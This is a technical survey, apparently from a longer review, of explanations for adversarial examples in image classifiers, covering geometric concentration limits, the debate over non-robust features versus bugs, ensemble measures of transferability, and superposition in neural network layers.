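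Goodfellow and colleagues trained digit classifiers on noise that was no larger per pixel than the attack, and the formula may also explain why this did not protect them. To move the nearest error from 0.23 to 0.46, a classifier must keep its error rate at 1% when σ is 0.2 and the noise vector has length 11. Ford and colleagues trained on noise much larger than the attack, and robustness improved moderately.

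The link between noise and attacks has exceptions. The digit classifier that Mądry and colleagues trained adversarially became more robust to small changes but no more accurate on noisy images, so its error region cannot resemble a half-space. The formula also uses the error rate in noise as an input, and those errors are hard to remove. A network that Ford and colleagues trained on noisy photographs labelled 99.9% of its training pictures correctly but only 77.5% of new ones with the same noise.

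### How much does the geometry of real images force?

Human vision is the usual counterexample to the claim that adversarial examples are unavoidable. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) points out that changes made to fool networks do not fool people. This evidence is limited because nobody can compute the gradient of a person's visual system and search for the worst change to a picture. Partly robust networks are better evidence. In the paper's comparison, under attacks that changed each pixel value by at most 8/255, an ordinarily trained network classified none of the CIFAR-10 test photographs correctly, while a network from 2023 classified 71% correctly. Both networks were tested on the same photographs, so geometry cannot have forced all of the first network's failures.

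Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Empirically Measuring Concentration*, estimated how much adversarial vulnerability is unavoidable because of geometry. They looked for a region that contained about as many pictures as a trained classifier gets wrong, while minimizing the number of other pictures that a permitted change could move into it. A classifier that erred only in that region would be as robust as concentration allows.

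| Pictures and limit | Error under attack, best region found | Error under attack, trained network |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, L∞ limit 0.3 | 8.3% | 10.7% |
| Handwritten digits, L2 limit 1.5 | 2.1% | 20% |
| CIFAR-10, L∞ limit 8/255 | 29.2% | 53.0% |

For digits under the L∞ limit, geometry could account for most of the failures. On CIFAR-10, however, the trained network's error rose by 40 percentage points under attack, while the best region found grew by only 15. A better region may exist, so even 15 points may overstate the increase that geometry makes unavoidable. But the method finds regions, not classifiers, and there may be no practical way to train a network whose errors stay inside such a region. Fawzi and colleagues found a larger gap with their own method. Their limit allows a CIFAR-10 classifier for which fooling a quarter of the photographs takes changes as large as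 10% of a photograph's length. Changes of 0.02% were enough for an ordinary network and 0.2% for an adversarially trained one, although they think their limit is too high.

Recent work explains why the theorems are so uninformative for photographs. *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable* (2023) proves that a robust classifier can exist only if at least one class is localised, meaning nearly all its pictures fit into a tiny volume. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues tested for this by fitting a box around each class and writing its volume as e^(−λn). For photographs of vegetable seeds, the average λ rose from 0.80 at 32 by 32 pixels to 2.91 at 96 by 96. Shafahi and colleagues' limit is informative only if πγ is larger than λ, where γ is the mean squared change per value. In successful attacks γ is typically 0.0001 or less, which makes πγ thousands of times smaller than λ. The estimate of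 λ is rough because the researchers had to create dozens of altered copies of each photograph, but it would have to be thousands of times too high for the limit to be informative.

Yet attacks did get easier as the number of pixels grew. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues needed a typical change of about 4 brightness levels at 64 by 64 pixels, and 1.7 at 400 by 400, to fool the adversarially trained version of ResNet-50, a standard network, on 90% of the seed photographs. Their larger pictures contained real extra detail, unlike digits enlarged by copying pixels. The researchers leave open whether the effect comes from the data or from the networks. According to *From Approximation to Emergence*, concentration alone is probably not a sufficient explanation.

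Salvatore and colleagues move the geometric argument from the data to the network. They consider all inputs, including meaningless ones, to which a network gives a label with more than 90% confidence, and measure how many dimensions this set fills. Their main measure is the participation ratio

$$\frac{\left(\sum_j \lambda_j\right)^2}{\sum_j \lambda_j^2}$$

where each λ is now the variance of the set along one direction. If two directions have equal variance and the rest have none, the ratio is 2. Real CIFAR-10 photographs of one class have a ratio of about 10. The set that an ordinary network labels confidently has a ratio of about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072, so it passes close to almost any picture. Across 18 networks, the ratio fell as robustness rose, to about 250 in the most robust.

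This number, unlike the dimension of the input space, can change with training, so it could account for the differences between networks. But the correlation doesn't establish a cause. To sample the set, the researchers started from random noise and adjusted it until the network became confident. If a small adjustment is enough, the samples are still mostly noise and fill nearly every dimension. The high ratio may therefore be partly a consequence of the vulnerability it is supposed to explain.

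*Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) also uses a geometric argument, this time about convolutional networks with random weights. These networks are untrained, so their vulnerability to adversarial examples cannot come from patterns in training data.

### Too little data, too little computation, or dimples

Robust classifiers might exist but be hard to learn. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (2018) studies two classes that are bell-shaped clouds around opposite centres. One example can be enough to learn an accurate classifier, but the number needed for a robust one grows at least as fast as √n. When weights are learned from few examples, their errors mostly cancel on an ordinary input, but an attacker can choose a change to the input that makes them add up. The ellipsoid network fits this account,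 since more data removed its adversarial examples. Extra data also help on photographs, and Salvatore and colleagues note that some of the best defences train on additional, computer-generated pictures.

The obstacle to robustness could be computational rather than geometric. Bubeck, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples from Cryptographic Pseudo-Random Generators*, built a task for which a very robust classifier exists but, under a standard cryptographic assumption, no efficient algorithm can learn one. Their result gives no reason to think that recognising animals is such a task, and the steady gains from adversarial training suggest that at least partial robustness is learnable.

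In *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*, Shamir and Melamed (2021) describe how training might put the decision boundary close to every image. They assume that natural images lie near a surface with far fewer dimensions than the input space. In their model, the boundary first moves close to this surface, then forms shallow dimples that put each training image on the correct side. A short step off the surface then crosses the boundary, and the change looks like noise because it leads away from natural images. Like boundary tilting, this explanation relies on directions in which natural images hardly vary.

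The main difficulty for this model is that errors also occur on the surface. Gilmer and colleagues found errors without leaving the spheres. Fawzi and colleagues tested CIFAR-10 networks, using an image generator to stand in for the surface. For an ordinary network, the change needed to alter the label was about 30 times larger if the picture had to stay on the surface. After adversarial training, it was only about 4 times larger. Dimples could therefore explain why the smallest changes are so small, but not why errors occur on the surface.

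### Which errors lie nearby?

A limit on distance can explain why a chosen change may be much smaller than a random one. The same geometry also covers attacks that alter only a few values, for which Shafahi and colleagues proved a version of the limit. If U = 1, altering 128 of 3,072 values is enough for 99% of pictures. The argument doesn't extend to rotations and shifts, because an attacker who chooses one angle and two shifts searches only three dimensions, where concentration has almost no effect.

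Distance also doesn't determine which error an attacker will find. For one photograph of a panda, the noise formula of Ford and colleagues predicted an image labeled "miniature poodle" at a distance of 0.246, and an attack found one at 0.189. Another attack, which could produce any wrong label, reached "indri", a kind of lemur, at 0.024. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues extended the theory to attacks that aim for a particular label and showed that, under its assumptions, the extra distance required becomes negligible as dimensions increase. But if every wrong label is about equally close, geometry doesn't explain why the different models that Goodfellow and colleagues tested often gave the same one.

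Geometry allows models to share weaknesses. Fawzi and colleagues proved that, for data from a smooth generator, two classifiers that rarely disagree can almost always be fooled by the same small change. The proof doesn't guarantee that a change found by attacking one model will fool the other. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) attributes adversarial examples to brittle but highly predictive patterns in the data, which could lead separately trained models to make the same mistakes.

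## Are adversarial examples features of the data or bugs of the model?

Training rewards a classifier for correct labels, whatever patterns it uses to reach them. If a faint texture predicts "dog" as reliably as a tail does, the loss does not favour the tail. Ilyas and colleagues argued that photographs contain many such textures, that networks learn them because they also work on new photographs, and that an attack succeeds by changing them to indicate another class. A panda photograph altered to be labelled "gibbon" would then contain genuine evidence for "gibbon" that people cannot see. On the opposing view, the altered photograph is an adversarial bug, meaning that the attack exploits a flaw in one trained network and the change has nothing to do with gibbons.

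### When is a feature non-robust?

Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number, scaled so that its average over the data is zero and its variance is one. With two labels, written +1 and −1, a feature is ρ-useful if it correlates with the label:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[y\, f(x)\right] \ge \rho, \qquad \rho > 0$$

It is γ-robustly useful if some of the correlation survives when an attacker makes the worst permitted change δ to every image:

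$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\inf_{\delta \in S} y\, f(x+\delta)\right] \ge \gamma, \qquad \gamma > 0$$

Here inf is the lowest value the attacker can reach. A useful, non-robust feature meets the first condition but fails the second, even with γ set to zero. Because the definition depends on S, a feature can be robust to one family of attacks but not to another.

Goh (2019), in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, worked out the second quantity for linear features, meaning weighted sums of the inputs. Under an L2 limit of ε, it is

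$$\mathbb{E}\left[y\, f(x)\right] - \epsilon\,\frac{\|a\|_2}{\sigma_a}$$

where a is the list of weights and σ_a is the standard deviation of the weighted sum over the data. Suppose an input has two coordinates, each with a correlation of 0.9 with the label. The first has a standard deviation of 1 and the second of 0.01. If ε is 0.05, a feature that reads the first coordinate falls from 0.9 to 0.85 under attack. A feature that reads the second falls to 0.9 − 5 = −4.1, so the attacker can make it point firmly to the wrong label. The second coordinate is like the low-variance directions in Tanay and Griffin's boundary tilting, except that here it carries information about the label.

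Goh looked for features of this kind in photographs of trucks and frogs, using the main directions in which the photographs vary. The fragile directions were poor predictors, but adding many of them together produced a feature that was both useful and non-robust. Goh also found a flaw in the definition, since a robust, useful feature combined with a fragile one that predicts nothing still counts as useful and non-robust. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, similarly called the definition vacuous, because for every robust feature there is a non-robust one that agrees with it on all the data. Finding a feature that meets the definition therefore does not show that photographs contain fragile patterns that predict anything.

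### Two rebuilt training sets

Ilyas and colleagues looked for evidence by changing the training data but not the training method. To build their "robust" dataset, they first trained a network adversarially and treated the activations at its last layer before the output as the features it uses. For each training photograph, say of a ship, they picked another at random, such as a frog. They adjusted the frog picture's pixels over 1,000 steps until its activations at that layer matched the ship's, and labelled the result "ship". Features the robust network doesn't use should stay roughly as they were in the frog picture, and because that picture was chosen at random, those features give no information about the label. They then trained a new network on these images in the ordinary way and tested it on the original CIFAR-10 test photographs.

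| Training | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy at L2 limit 0.25 | Accuracy at L2 limit 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, on the original photographs | 95.3% | 4.5% | 0.0% |
| Ordinary, on the "robust" dataset | 85.4% | 48.2% | 21.9% |
| Ordinary, on a dataset built with a standard network | 87.7% | 0.8% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial, on the original photographs | 90.8% | 82.5% | 70.9% |

The third row is a control. Ilyas and colleagues repeated the construction with an ordinarily trained network in place of the robust one, and a new network trained on the resulting data had almost no robustness. The robustness in the second row must therefore come from the robust network's features, not from the construction itself. It is still well below what adversarial training achieves.

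The second construction produces images that look mislabelled. Ilyas and colleagues trained an ordinary network, then used projected gradient descent to change each training photograph until the network gave it a chosen target label. They limited the change to an L2 distance of 0.5, which is about 2 out of 255 brightness levels per value if spread evenly. They then replaced the photograph's label with the target. They picked the target at random for each photograph in one version and used a fixed target for each class in the other, so that every cat was labelled "deer" and every deer "dog". They trained a new network on the relabelled images and tested it on unaltered photographs with their correct labels. They did the same with ImageNet photographs of animals sorted into nine groups.

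| Training set | Test accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Test accuracy, nine ImageNet groups |
|---|---|---|
| Original photographs | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Relabelled, random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Relabelled, fixed targets | 43.7% | 64.4% |

With fixed targets, a network that learned from the visible content of the pictures would call every cat a deer and score close to zero on CIFAR-10, where guessing would score 10%. The new network instead gave 43.7% of the test photographs their correct label and only 16.2% the shifted one, so it had learned to recognise deer from tiny changes to pictures of cats.

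Blind spots in the first network alone can't easily explain this result, because a pattern found only there would not help another network recognise a real deer. The result also rules out mixtures of the kind that Goh constructed as the whole explanation, because an attack on such a mixture would reverse only the useless part and leave the robust part attached to the wrong label. When Ilyas and colleagues made the changes with an adversarially trained network, the new network did learn the wrong labels, giving the shifted label 65.5% of the time and the correct one 5.8% of the time.

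The experiment does not prove that the predictive patterns fooled the first network. A single change could contain both a bug that causes the error and a trace of the target class. In Nakkiran's example, an attacker alters a picture of a dog so that a network will call it a plane. Planes usually appear against blue sky, so following the gradient may make the picture slightly bluer, whether or not the blue changes the label.

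### Shared features and mismatched distances

If two networks learn the same fragile features, an attack that reverses those features in one should also work on the other. Ilyas and colleagues tested this with five network designs. They trained each design on the fixed-target dataset made with a ResNet-50 and measured its accuracy on ordinary test photographs. They also trained each design normally and measured how often attacks on the ResNet-50 fooled it. The designs that learned more from the relabelled images were also fooled more often. This result fits the account, but five designs is a small sample, and a design that resembles ResNet-50 in some other way might score high on both measures.

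Ilyas and colleagues also proved a theorem about two classes that form bell-shaped clouds of the same shape around opposite centres. The best classifier for these clouds measures distance relative to the spread of the data, so a step of 0.1 is small in a direction where the points vary by 1 and large in one where they vary by 0.01. The size of an attack is measured in ordinary straight-line distance, which is the same in all directions. The theorem attributes the damage an attacker can do to the mismatch between the two distances. For a given total variance, the damage is smallest when the clouds are equally wide in every direction. A further theorem shows that adversarial training blends the two distances, so the classifier relies less on narrow directions even when they predict the label well.

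In the theorem, what counts as "non-robust" depends on the data and the attacker's limit, not on overfitting or the design of a network. But results about Gaussian data do not always carry over to photographs. *Unique properties of adversarially trained linear classifiers on Gaussian data* (2020) describes a two-class Gaussian problem in which a classifier can reach perfect test accuracy even after an arbitrarily strong attacker has altered its training data so that nearly every label is wrong. Classifiers of CIFAR-10 photographs do not have this property.

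### The *Distill* discussion

In August 2019 the online journal *Distill* published comments on the paper, many with new experiments, and replies from its authors. In one comment, *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) asked whether the new networks might have learned from robust features after all. Suppose a robust feature is +1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and an attack can shift it by only 0.1. If the targets are random, the large values average out over the dataset, and only the small shifts towards the target still correlate with the label. A network could learn the feature from these shifts.

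To measure this leakage, Goh trained a linear classifier on the relabelled images using only ten provably robust linear features, then tested it on ordinary photographs. With random targets, it reached 23.5% accuracy, so robust features could explain part of the 63.3% that Ilyas and colleagues reported. More complex robust features might explain more. With fixed targets, its accuracy was 6.8%, worse than guessing, because the large values of each feature pointed to the wrong label and outweighed the small shifts. The 43.7% that Ilyas and colleagues reported with fixed targets is therefore better evidence for non-robust features than the 63.3%.

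Eric Wallace's comment, *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, suggested that the new network might just be copying the old one, as a student network can learn from a teacher's answers even when many are wrong. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) replied in *Discussion and Author Responses* that their experiments worked across different network designs, so the new network could not be copying the old one's weights. It could copy only the features, and those would not help on real photographs unless they were predictive. The reply seems right, but it means the experiment shows what the first network had learned, and a different network might have learned something else.

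Nakkiran's experiment is the most direct evidence for bugs. He set out to fool one CIFAR-10 network while leaving ten others, trained from different random starting weights, unaffected. At each step, his method lowers

$$L(f, x, t) + \frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10} L(f_i, x, y)$$

where f is the network under attack, t is the target label, the f_i are the other ten networks and y is the true label. With changes of up to 8/255 per value, the method fooled the attacked network on 98.6% of images, almost as often as ordinary projected gradient descent did. But only 0.8% of the images also fooled a newly trained network into giving the target label, compared with 52.1% for the ordinary attack.

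Nakkiran then repeated the fixed-target experiment with these images. The new network labelled only 2.5% of ordinary test photographs correctly and gave 75.9% the shifted label, so it had learned from the visible content. The low score probably exaggerates this effect a little, because the second part of the formula strengthens the evidence for the true class in each picture and so ties that evidence more closely to the wrong label. Even so, the experiment shows that nearly every test image has an adversarial bug within 8/255.

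Nakkiran's comparison also weakens a reply by Engstrom and colleagues. They argued that if attacks added only faint traces of the target class, the new network would mostly learn from the visible content. In their experiment, it mostly learned the fragile patterns instead. But with Nakkiran's ordinary L∞ attack, the new network labelled 23.7% of test photographs correctly and gave 40.4% the shifted label, as it would if it had learned from the visible content. Which kind of feature the network mostly learns evidently depends on the details of the attack and the training.

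Bugs can arise even when the data contain no fragile pattern. Nakkiran generated images that were all black or all white, with a little random noise in each pixel, and gave 10% of them the wrong label. With black as −1 and white as +1, a simple linear classifier can withstand changes of up to 0.9 per pixel. A neural network was also robust after one pass through the data, but after it was trained until it fitted 99.9% of 10,000 such images, wrong labels included, a change of 0.01 made it fail on almost all test images. In *How benign is benign overfitting?*, Sanyal, Dokania and Kanade (2020) found several wrong labels in standard datasets of handwritten digits and small photographs, and identified such labels as one cause of vulnerability. They add that removing the wrong labels does not by itself make a network robust.

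The original paper had already conceded in a footnote that adversarial vulnerability might have other causes. In their reply, Engstrom and colleagues said they had not meant to claim that adversarial examples cannot be bugs, or that these examples come purely from the dataset. They argued that fixing bugs will not be enough, because a network without bugs would still use fragile patterns that predict the label. They also took Nakkiran's result as support for their explanation of transfer, since examples that did not transfer also taught a new network nothing useful. After this exchange, the two sides agreed that both kinds of adversarial example exist, but nobody had measured how common each was.

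### Are the features real?

Buckner recommends triangulation, a method from sociology, to tell real patterns from artefacts of the way a network learns. If several very different methods find the same pattern, it is less likely to be an artefact of any one of them. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) in effect ran such a test in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, comparing ordinary supervised learning, which uses labels, with three methods that learn from images alone. Contrastive learning trains a network to give two altered versions of a photograph similar activations, masked image modelling trains it to fill in missing patches, and diffusion modelling trains it to remove noise.

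Li and colleagues built robust and non-robust versions of CIFAR-10 using supervised networks, as Ilyas and colleagues had done. They trained a network on each version with each of four methods, added a linear classifier, and divided its accuracy by what the same method achieves with ordinary photographs. The lowest ratio was 0.79 for the robust version and 0.31 for the non-robust version. Non-robust features taken from a contrastive network also transferred poorly to other methods. A new network trained on a dataset of these features reached 60% accuracy with contrastive learning, but 19% with supervised learning and 10% with masked image modelling, which is no better than guessing.

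Attacks followed the same pattern, transferring well between three supervised networks of different designs but poorly between learning methods, even when the design was the same. Some of the poor transfer came from how the researchers computed the attack. An attack on the full contrastive objective lowered a classifier's accuracy only from 78.5% to 70.3%, but a simpler one that moved the image's activations away from their original values lowered it to 33.2%.

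Li and colleagues concluded that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to one way of learning. Their result counts against the idea that any sufficiently perceptive observer would see these patterns as part of what a dog looks like. It does not refute the account of Ilyas and colleagues, which concerns classifiers trained on labels, and such classifiers can share a shortcut. A faint pattern might also be real yet useless for filling in missing patches, because it carries little information about the rest of the picture.

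Medical images give similar results. Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026), in *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*, repeated the random-target experiment on five sets of scans and tissue images. On the tissue images, a network trained only on relabelled pictures reached 59% accuracy, against 11% for guessing. Random targets allow the leakage that Goh measured, so some of that accuracy may come from robust features. Adversarial training, which discourages the use of fragile patterns, lowered accuracy on ordinary tissue images from 89% to 76% but raised it from 25% to 46% on images with added blur, noise and similar damage. The fragile patterns therefore help mainly when new images closely resemble the training images.

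Even on unaltered photographs, a pattern that helps on average can mislead in a particular case. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Jammers*, compared an ordinary ResNet-50 with an adversarially trained one on 50,000 ImageNet photographs. Only the ordinary network was right on 10.0% of them, and only the robust network was right on 4.3%. When the researchers removed the finest detail from the photographs in that 4.3%, the ordinary network got 31.8% of them right, which they take as a sign that the detail had been misleading it. But they had selected these photographs because the ordinary network was wrong about them, and almost any alteration will correct some borderline errors. After 2% was cropped from the edge, about a third of the photographs left the group and others replaced them, which supports this simpler explanation.

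### An ensemble measure of bugs

In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) measured how many successful attacks are of each kind. Their method extends Nakkiran's idea. An attack that alters a real pattern in the data should also affect other networks that learned the same task, while one that exploits a bug should barely affect them.

For each network under attack, Crawford and colleagues trained four more in the same way from different random seeds, and averaged their output probabilities. They compared this average for the original image x and the attacked image x′ using the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is zero when two lists of probabilities are identical and grows as they diverge. They then divided by the typical distance D between ordinary images that carry the same two labels:

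$$JS_\Delta = \frac{JS\left(\tilde{f}(x),\, \tilde{f}(x')\right)}{D}$$

A score near 1 means that the four networks' average output differs about as much between the original and attacked images as it does between, for example, a real cat and a real deer. If the outputs for a typical cat and deer are 0.8 apart, and an attack that gets a cat classified as a deer moves the average output by 0.02, the score is 0.025, which makes the example a bug if the cut-off is 0.05.

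Two checks support the measure. In the first, Crawford and colleagues made non-transferable examples with Nakkiran's method and trained new networks on them, using the target labels. The networks reached 11.3% accuracy with random targets and 7.8% with fixed ones, compared with 62.0% and 33.4% for ordinary attacks. The random-target figure is close to guessing, and it is the cleaner result because strengthening the true class cannot tie that class to any one wrong label when targets are random. The second check altered the attacked images with the random flips, crops, small rotations and colour shifts used in training. Afterwards, 95% of ordinary attacked images kept their target label, but only 4% of the non-transferable ones did, and 86% returned to their true label.

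Crawford and colleagues then attacked an ordinary CIFAR-10 network with projected gradient descent at several strengths and scored every successful attack.

| Largest change per value | 1/255 | 3/255 | 5/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy under attack | 66.5% | 3.7% | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| Bugs at cut-off 0.01 | 23.1% | 14.3% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| Bugs at cut-off 0.05 | 51.4% | 32.3% | 10.4% | 0.1% |
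| Bugs at cut-off 0.10 | 64.3% | 39.6% | 14.5% | 0.2% |

At the middle cut-off, about half the successful attacks at 1/255 were bugs, and almost none were at 8/255. The number of bugs fell only above 3/255, however, because more attacks succeeded as strength increased. The network classified 94.1% of photographs correctly before the attack. At 1/255, the attack fooled it on roughly 28% of all photographs, so bugs occurred on about 14%. At 3/255, a smaller share of the successful attacks were bugs, but the attack fooled the network on about 90% of photographs, so bugs occurred on about 29%. In a second dataset, of house numbers, the share of bugs also fell as attacks grew stronger.

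The share of successful attacks that are bugs also depends on the network. In an adversarially trained network, it was 26.1% at 8/255 and did not fall to 2.3% until 32/255. Adversarial training makes the network's features harder to reverse, so an attack needs a larger change to exploit them.

### Removing the bugs

Crawford and colleagues also tested a training method that turned out to act mainly on bugs. Sharpness-aware minimisation looks for parameters θ at which the loss stays low even after the worst small change to the parameters themselves:

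$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\|\nu\| < r} L(\theta+\nu, x, y)\right]$$

Here ν is the change to the parameters and r limits its size. Adversarial training has the same form but changes the input. Crawford and colleagues had noticed that bugs sit in narrow dips of the loss, which random changes to the image easily disturb. A method that avoids sharp dips might therefore remove bugs.

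At 1/255, sharpness-aware minimisation cut the share of successful attacks that were bugs from 51.4% to 9.2% and raised accuracy under attack from 66.5% to 79.1%. If accuracy without an attack stayed about the same, bugs fell from about 14% of all photographs to about 1%, while other successful attacks stayed at about 13% or 14%, so nearly the whole gain came from removing bugs. The method did not make the features harder to reverse. Using gradients from the four other networks, the researchers measured the smallest change that altered features enough to fool the network. Its average L2 length was 0.38 with or without sharpness-aware minimisation, and 1.61 after adversarial training.

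At 3/255, removing bugs cut their share from 32.3% to 8.0% but raised accuracy under attack only from 3.7% to 7.5%. For most photographs where the attack had succeeded through a bug, it could also succeed by reversing a feature. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrated this kind of redundancy with logic gates.

Crawford and colleagues also returned to the "robust" dataset. Li and colleagues had found that networks trained on it had little robustness under stronger tests, and suggested that some of the vulnerability must come from the model, not the data. Crawford and colleagues confirmed the weakness: at 8/255, such a network kept 2.0% accuracy, compared with 61.6% after adversarial training. But only 6.4% of the successful attacks on it scored as bugs. When they built another dataset from this network's own features, the images looked like those built from an ordinary network, so non-robust features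 had come back.

One explanation is that robust features are partly made of fragile ones. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) proposes that non-robust features respond to small patterns entangled with the larger ones that people recognise. A network trained on a dataset meant to contain only robust features can therefore still recognise an ear by its fine texture. This makes the first experiment of Ilyas and colleagues weaker evidence than it seemed. The experiment changed what the network learned and made it more robust to small changes, but it did not remove the non-robust features, so it cannot show how much vulnerability would remain without them.

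### How far to trust the shares

The measure assumes that an attack transfers because it alters a pattern in the data, but an attack could also transfer because the networks share a bug. All five networks have the same design and learn from the same photographs, including any with wrong labels. If they all distort their boundaries to fit the same mislabelled cat, an attack that exploits the distortion may fool all of them and count as a feature, although the distortion doesn't help to predict the labels of new photographs. Conversely, if only one network learns a pattern that does predict the label, an attack on that pattern will count as a bug. Training the other networks on separate photographs, or with different designs, would help to distinguish these cases. The comparison of training methods has a related weakness, because Crawford and colleagues trained each set of four by the same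 method as the network under attack. A method that makes networks more alike will therefore lower the measured share of bugs even if it removes none. The rise in accuracy under attack suggests that sharpness-aware minimisation did remove some bugs.

Crawford and colleagues say that bugs and feature-based examples probably lie on a continuum. Moving the cut-off from 0.01 to 0.10 raises the share of bugs at an attack strength of 1/255 from 23% to 64%, so the figure of "about half" depends partly on the choice of cut-off. An example that scores 0.06 does not count as a bug at the middle cut-off, even though the other networks hardly react to it. The training check compared ordinary attacks with examples designed not to transfer, and did not test whether a new network learns a middling amount from examples with middling scores. The finding that the share of bugs falls as attacks get stronger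 is more secure, because it holds at all three cut-offs.

The 0.1% at 8/255 describes only the attacks that ordinary projected gradient descent finds. Nakkiran searched for non-transferable attacks at the same strength and found them on nearly every image. In an ordinary network, then, an attacker at 8/255 can usually succeed by using either non-robust features or bugs, so neither is necessary. When the attacker uses the standard method, the account of Ilyas and colleagues correctly explains about half of attacks at 1/255, rising to nearly all at 8/255. That share doesn't show how many attacks would fail if the non-robust features were gone, because an attacker could still search for bugs.

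## Does superposition explain adversarial examples?

Ilyas and colleagues traced adversarial examples to fragile patterns in photographs, and Nakkiran traced some of them to quirks of a single network. Neither explanation describes how a network stores what it has learned, which the superposition account says is the source of the weakness. When a layer represents more features than it has dimensions, their directions must overlap, and an attacker can use the overlaps to change one feature by altering unrelated ones.

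### Five features in two dimensions

A layer with two numbers has room for only two directions at right angles. To represent five features, it can give each one an arrow of length 1 and space the arrows 72 degrees apart. The dot product of two of these arrows is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 0.31 for neighbours and −0.81 for arrows two steps apart.

Let a_i be the strength of feature i and v_i its arrow. The layer's activation is the sum of the arrows, each scaled by its strength:

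$$h = \sum_i a_i v_i$$

The next layer reads feature j by taking the dot product of h with v_j. Because the dot product of an arrow of length 1 with itself is 1, the reading is

$$v_j \cdot h = a_j + \sum_{i \ne j} a_i\,(v_j \cdot v_i)$$

The first term is the feature's true strength and the second is the interference. If only feature 0 is present, at strength 1, the five readings are 1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81 and 0.31. The largest is correct, and subtracting 0.31 from every reading and then applying a ReLU removes the false ones. But if features 1 and 4 are both present at strength 1, their readings are only 0.19 each, while the reading for feature 0, which is absent, is 0.62. Packing features this way therefore works only if they are sparse, meaning that few are present at once.

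In *Toy Models of Superposition* (Transformer Circuits Thread, 2022), Elhage, Hume and colleagues studied this trade-off in small artificial networks and suggested a link to adversarial examples. They warned that it was unclear how much would carry over to real networks.

Larger layers can pack features with less overlap. In 512 dimensions, two random directions typically have a dot product of about 0.04. The image classifier ResNet-18 scores 1,000 classes from 512 numbers, and the language model Llama 3 8B scores more than 128,000 pieces of text from 4,096 (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2026, *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*). Ordinary inputs contain few features at a time, so the interference usually stays small, but an attacker can produce combinations of features that ordinary inputs never contain.

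### The most damaging change

Stevinson and colleagues worked out the best attack on a simple network with no nonlinear units. An encoder, the matrix W_e, turns the input x into the activation h, and each class c has a vector w_c whose dot product with h is the class's score. A change δ to the input moves h by W_eδ. It therefore raises the score of class k relative to class j by

$$\delta \cdot W_e^{\top}(w_k - w_j)$$

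Among all changes of a given L2 length, the one that points the same way as the second factor has the largest effect:

$$\delta \propto W_e^{\top}(w_k - w_j)$$

The encoder's transpose (⊤) maps a direction in the layer back to the inputs. Suppose each input to the five-arrow layer is the evidence for one class, the true label is the class with the most evidence, and the class vectors are the same five arrows. To move the prediction from class 0 to class 1, the attacker changes each input in proportion to its arrow's overlap with v_1 minus its arrow's overlap with v_0.

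| Input | Overlap with v_1 | Overlap with v_0 | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.31 | 1 | −0.69 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.31 | 0.69 |
| 2 | 0.31 | −0.81 | 1.12 |
| 3 | −0.81 | −0.81 | 0 |
| 4 | −0.81 | 0.31 | −1.12 |

Inputs 2 and 4 change most, although they don't affect whether class 0 or class 1 has more evidence. Suppose the evidence is (1, 0.7, 0.1, 0, 0.1), which gives class 0 a score of 1.17 and class 1 a score of 0.96. A perturbation of length 0.12 in the best direction changes the evidence to about (0.96, 0.74, 0.17, 0, 0.03). Class 0 still has the most evidence, but its score falls to 1.05 while the score for class 1 rises to 1.07, so the network gets the answer wrong.

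With five dimensions, the class vectors could all be perpendicular. The best change would then alter only inputs 0 and 1, and would need a length of 0.21 to make both equal to 0.85. A longer change in the same direction would flip the prediction, but class 1 would also be the true label, so the altered input would not be an adversarial example.

The attacker's whole advantage here comes from overlap. An attacker who can change only inputs 0 and 1 in the two-dimensional layer also needs a length of 0.21. One who can change only inputs 2 and 4 succeeds by raising input 2 and lowering input 4 by 0.095 each, which leaves the evidence for classes 0 and 1 unchanged. The example also offers one explanation for why a trained network would give weight to inputs that don't matter, which the linear account did not explain. In this network, the weight is a side effect of storing those inputs in the same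 two dimensions as the inputs that do matter.

In a relabelling experiment by Ilyas and colleagues, a network trained on cat pictures altered to look like deer to another network learned to recognise real deer. Gorton and Lewis suggest that such alterations contain useful signals mixed by interference. In the five-class example, the same arithmetic gives an average change towards class 1, taken over the other four starting classes, proportional to (0.31, 1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81). The genuine evidence for class 1 rises most, so a new network could learn from it even though much of each individual change is irrelevant.

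However, the effect of crowding in a single layer is modest. If k features of equal length are spread evenly over m dimensions, a change can move one feature's reading at most √(k/m) times as far as a change of the same length to that feature alone. This factor is 2.2 for 100 features in 20 dimensions, and 1.4 for the 1,000 classes in ResNet-18's 512 dimensions. Gorton and Lewis argue that the damage builds up because false readings at one layer become inputs to the next. The toy models have only one compressed layer, so experiments on them cannot test this.

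### Attacks on networks with known features

Stevinson and colleagues trained networks of this kind on artificial data with sparse evidence for up to 90 classes. The correct label was always the class with the most total evidence, so they could recompute it after every attack and count the attack as a success only if the correct label had not changed. The networks were more than 95% accurate on ordinary inputs.

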